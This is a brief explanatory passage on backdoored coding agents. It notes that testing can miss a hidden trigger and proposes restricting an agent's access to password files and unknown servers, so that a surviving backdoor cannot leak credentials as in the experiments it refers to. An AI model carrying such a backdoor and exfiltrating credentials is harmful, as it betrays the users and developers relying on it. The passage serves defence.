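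Even repeated tests can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. Developers can reduce the harm from a missed backdoor by limiting what the agent can do. A coding agent that cannot read password files or send data to unfamiliar servers cannot leak credentials as in these experiments, even if its backdoor survives all later training.
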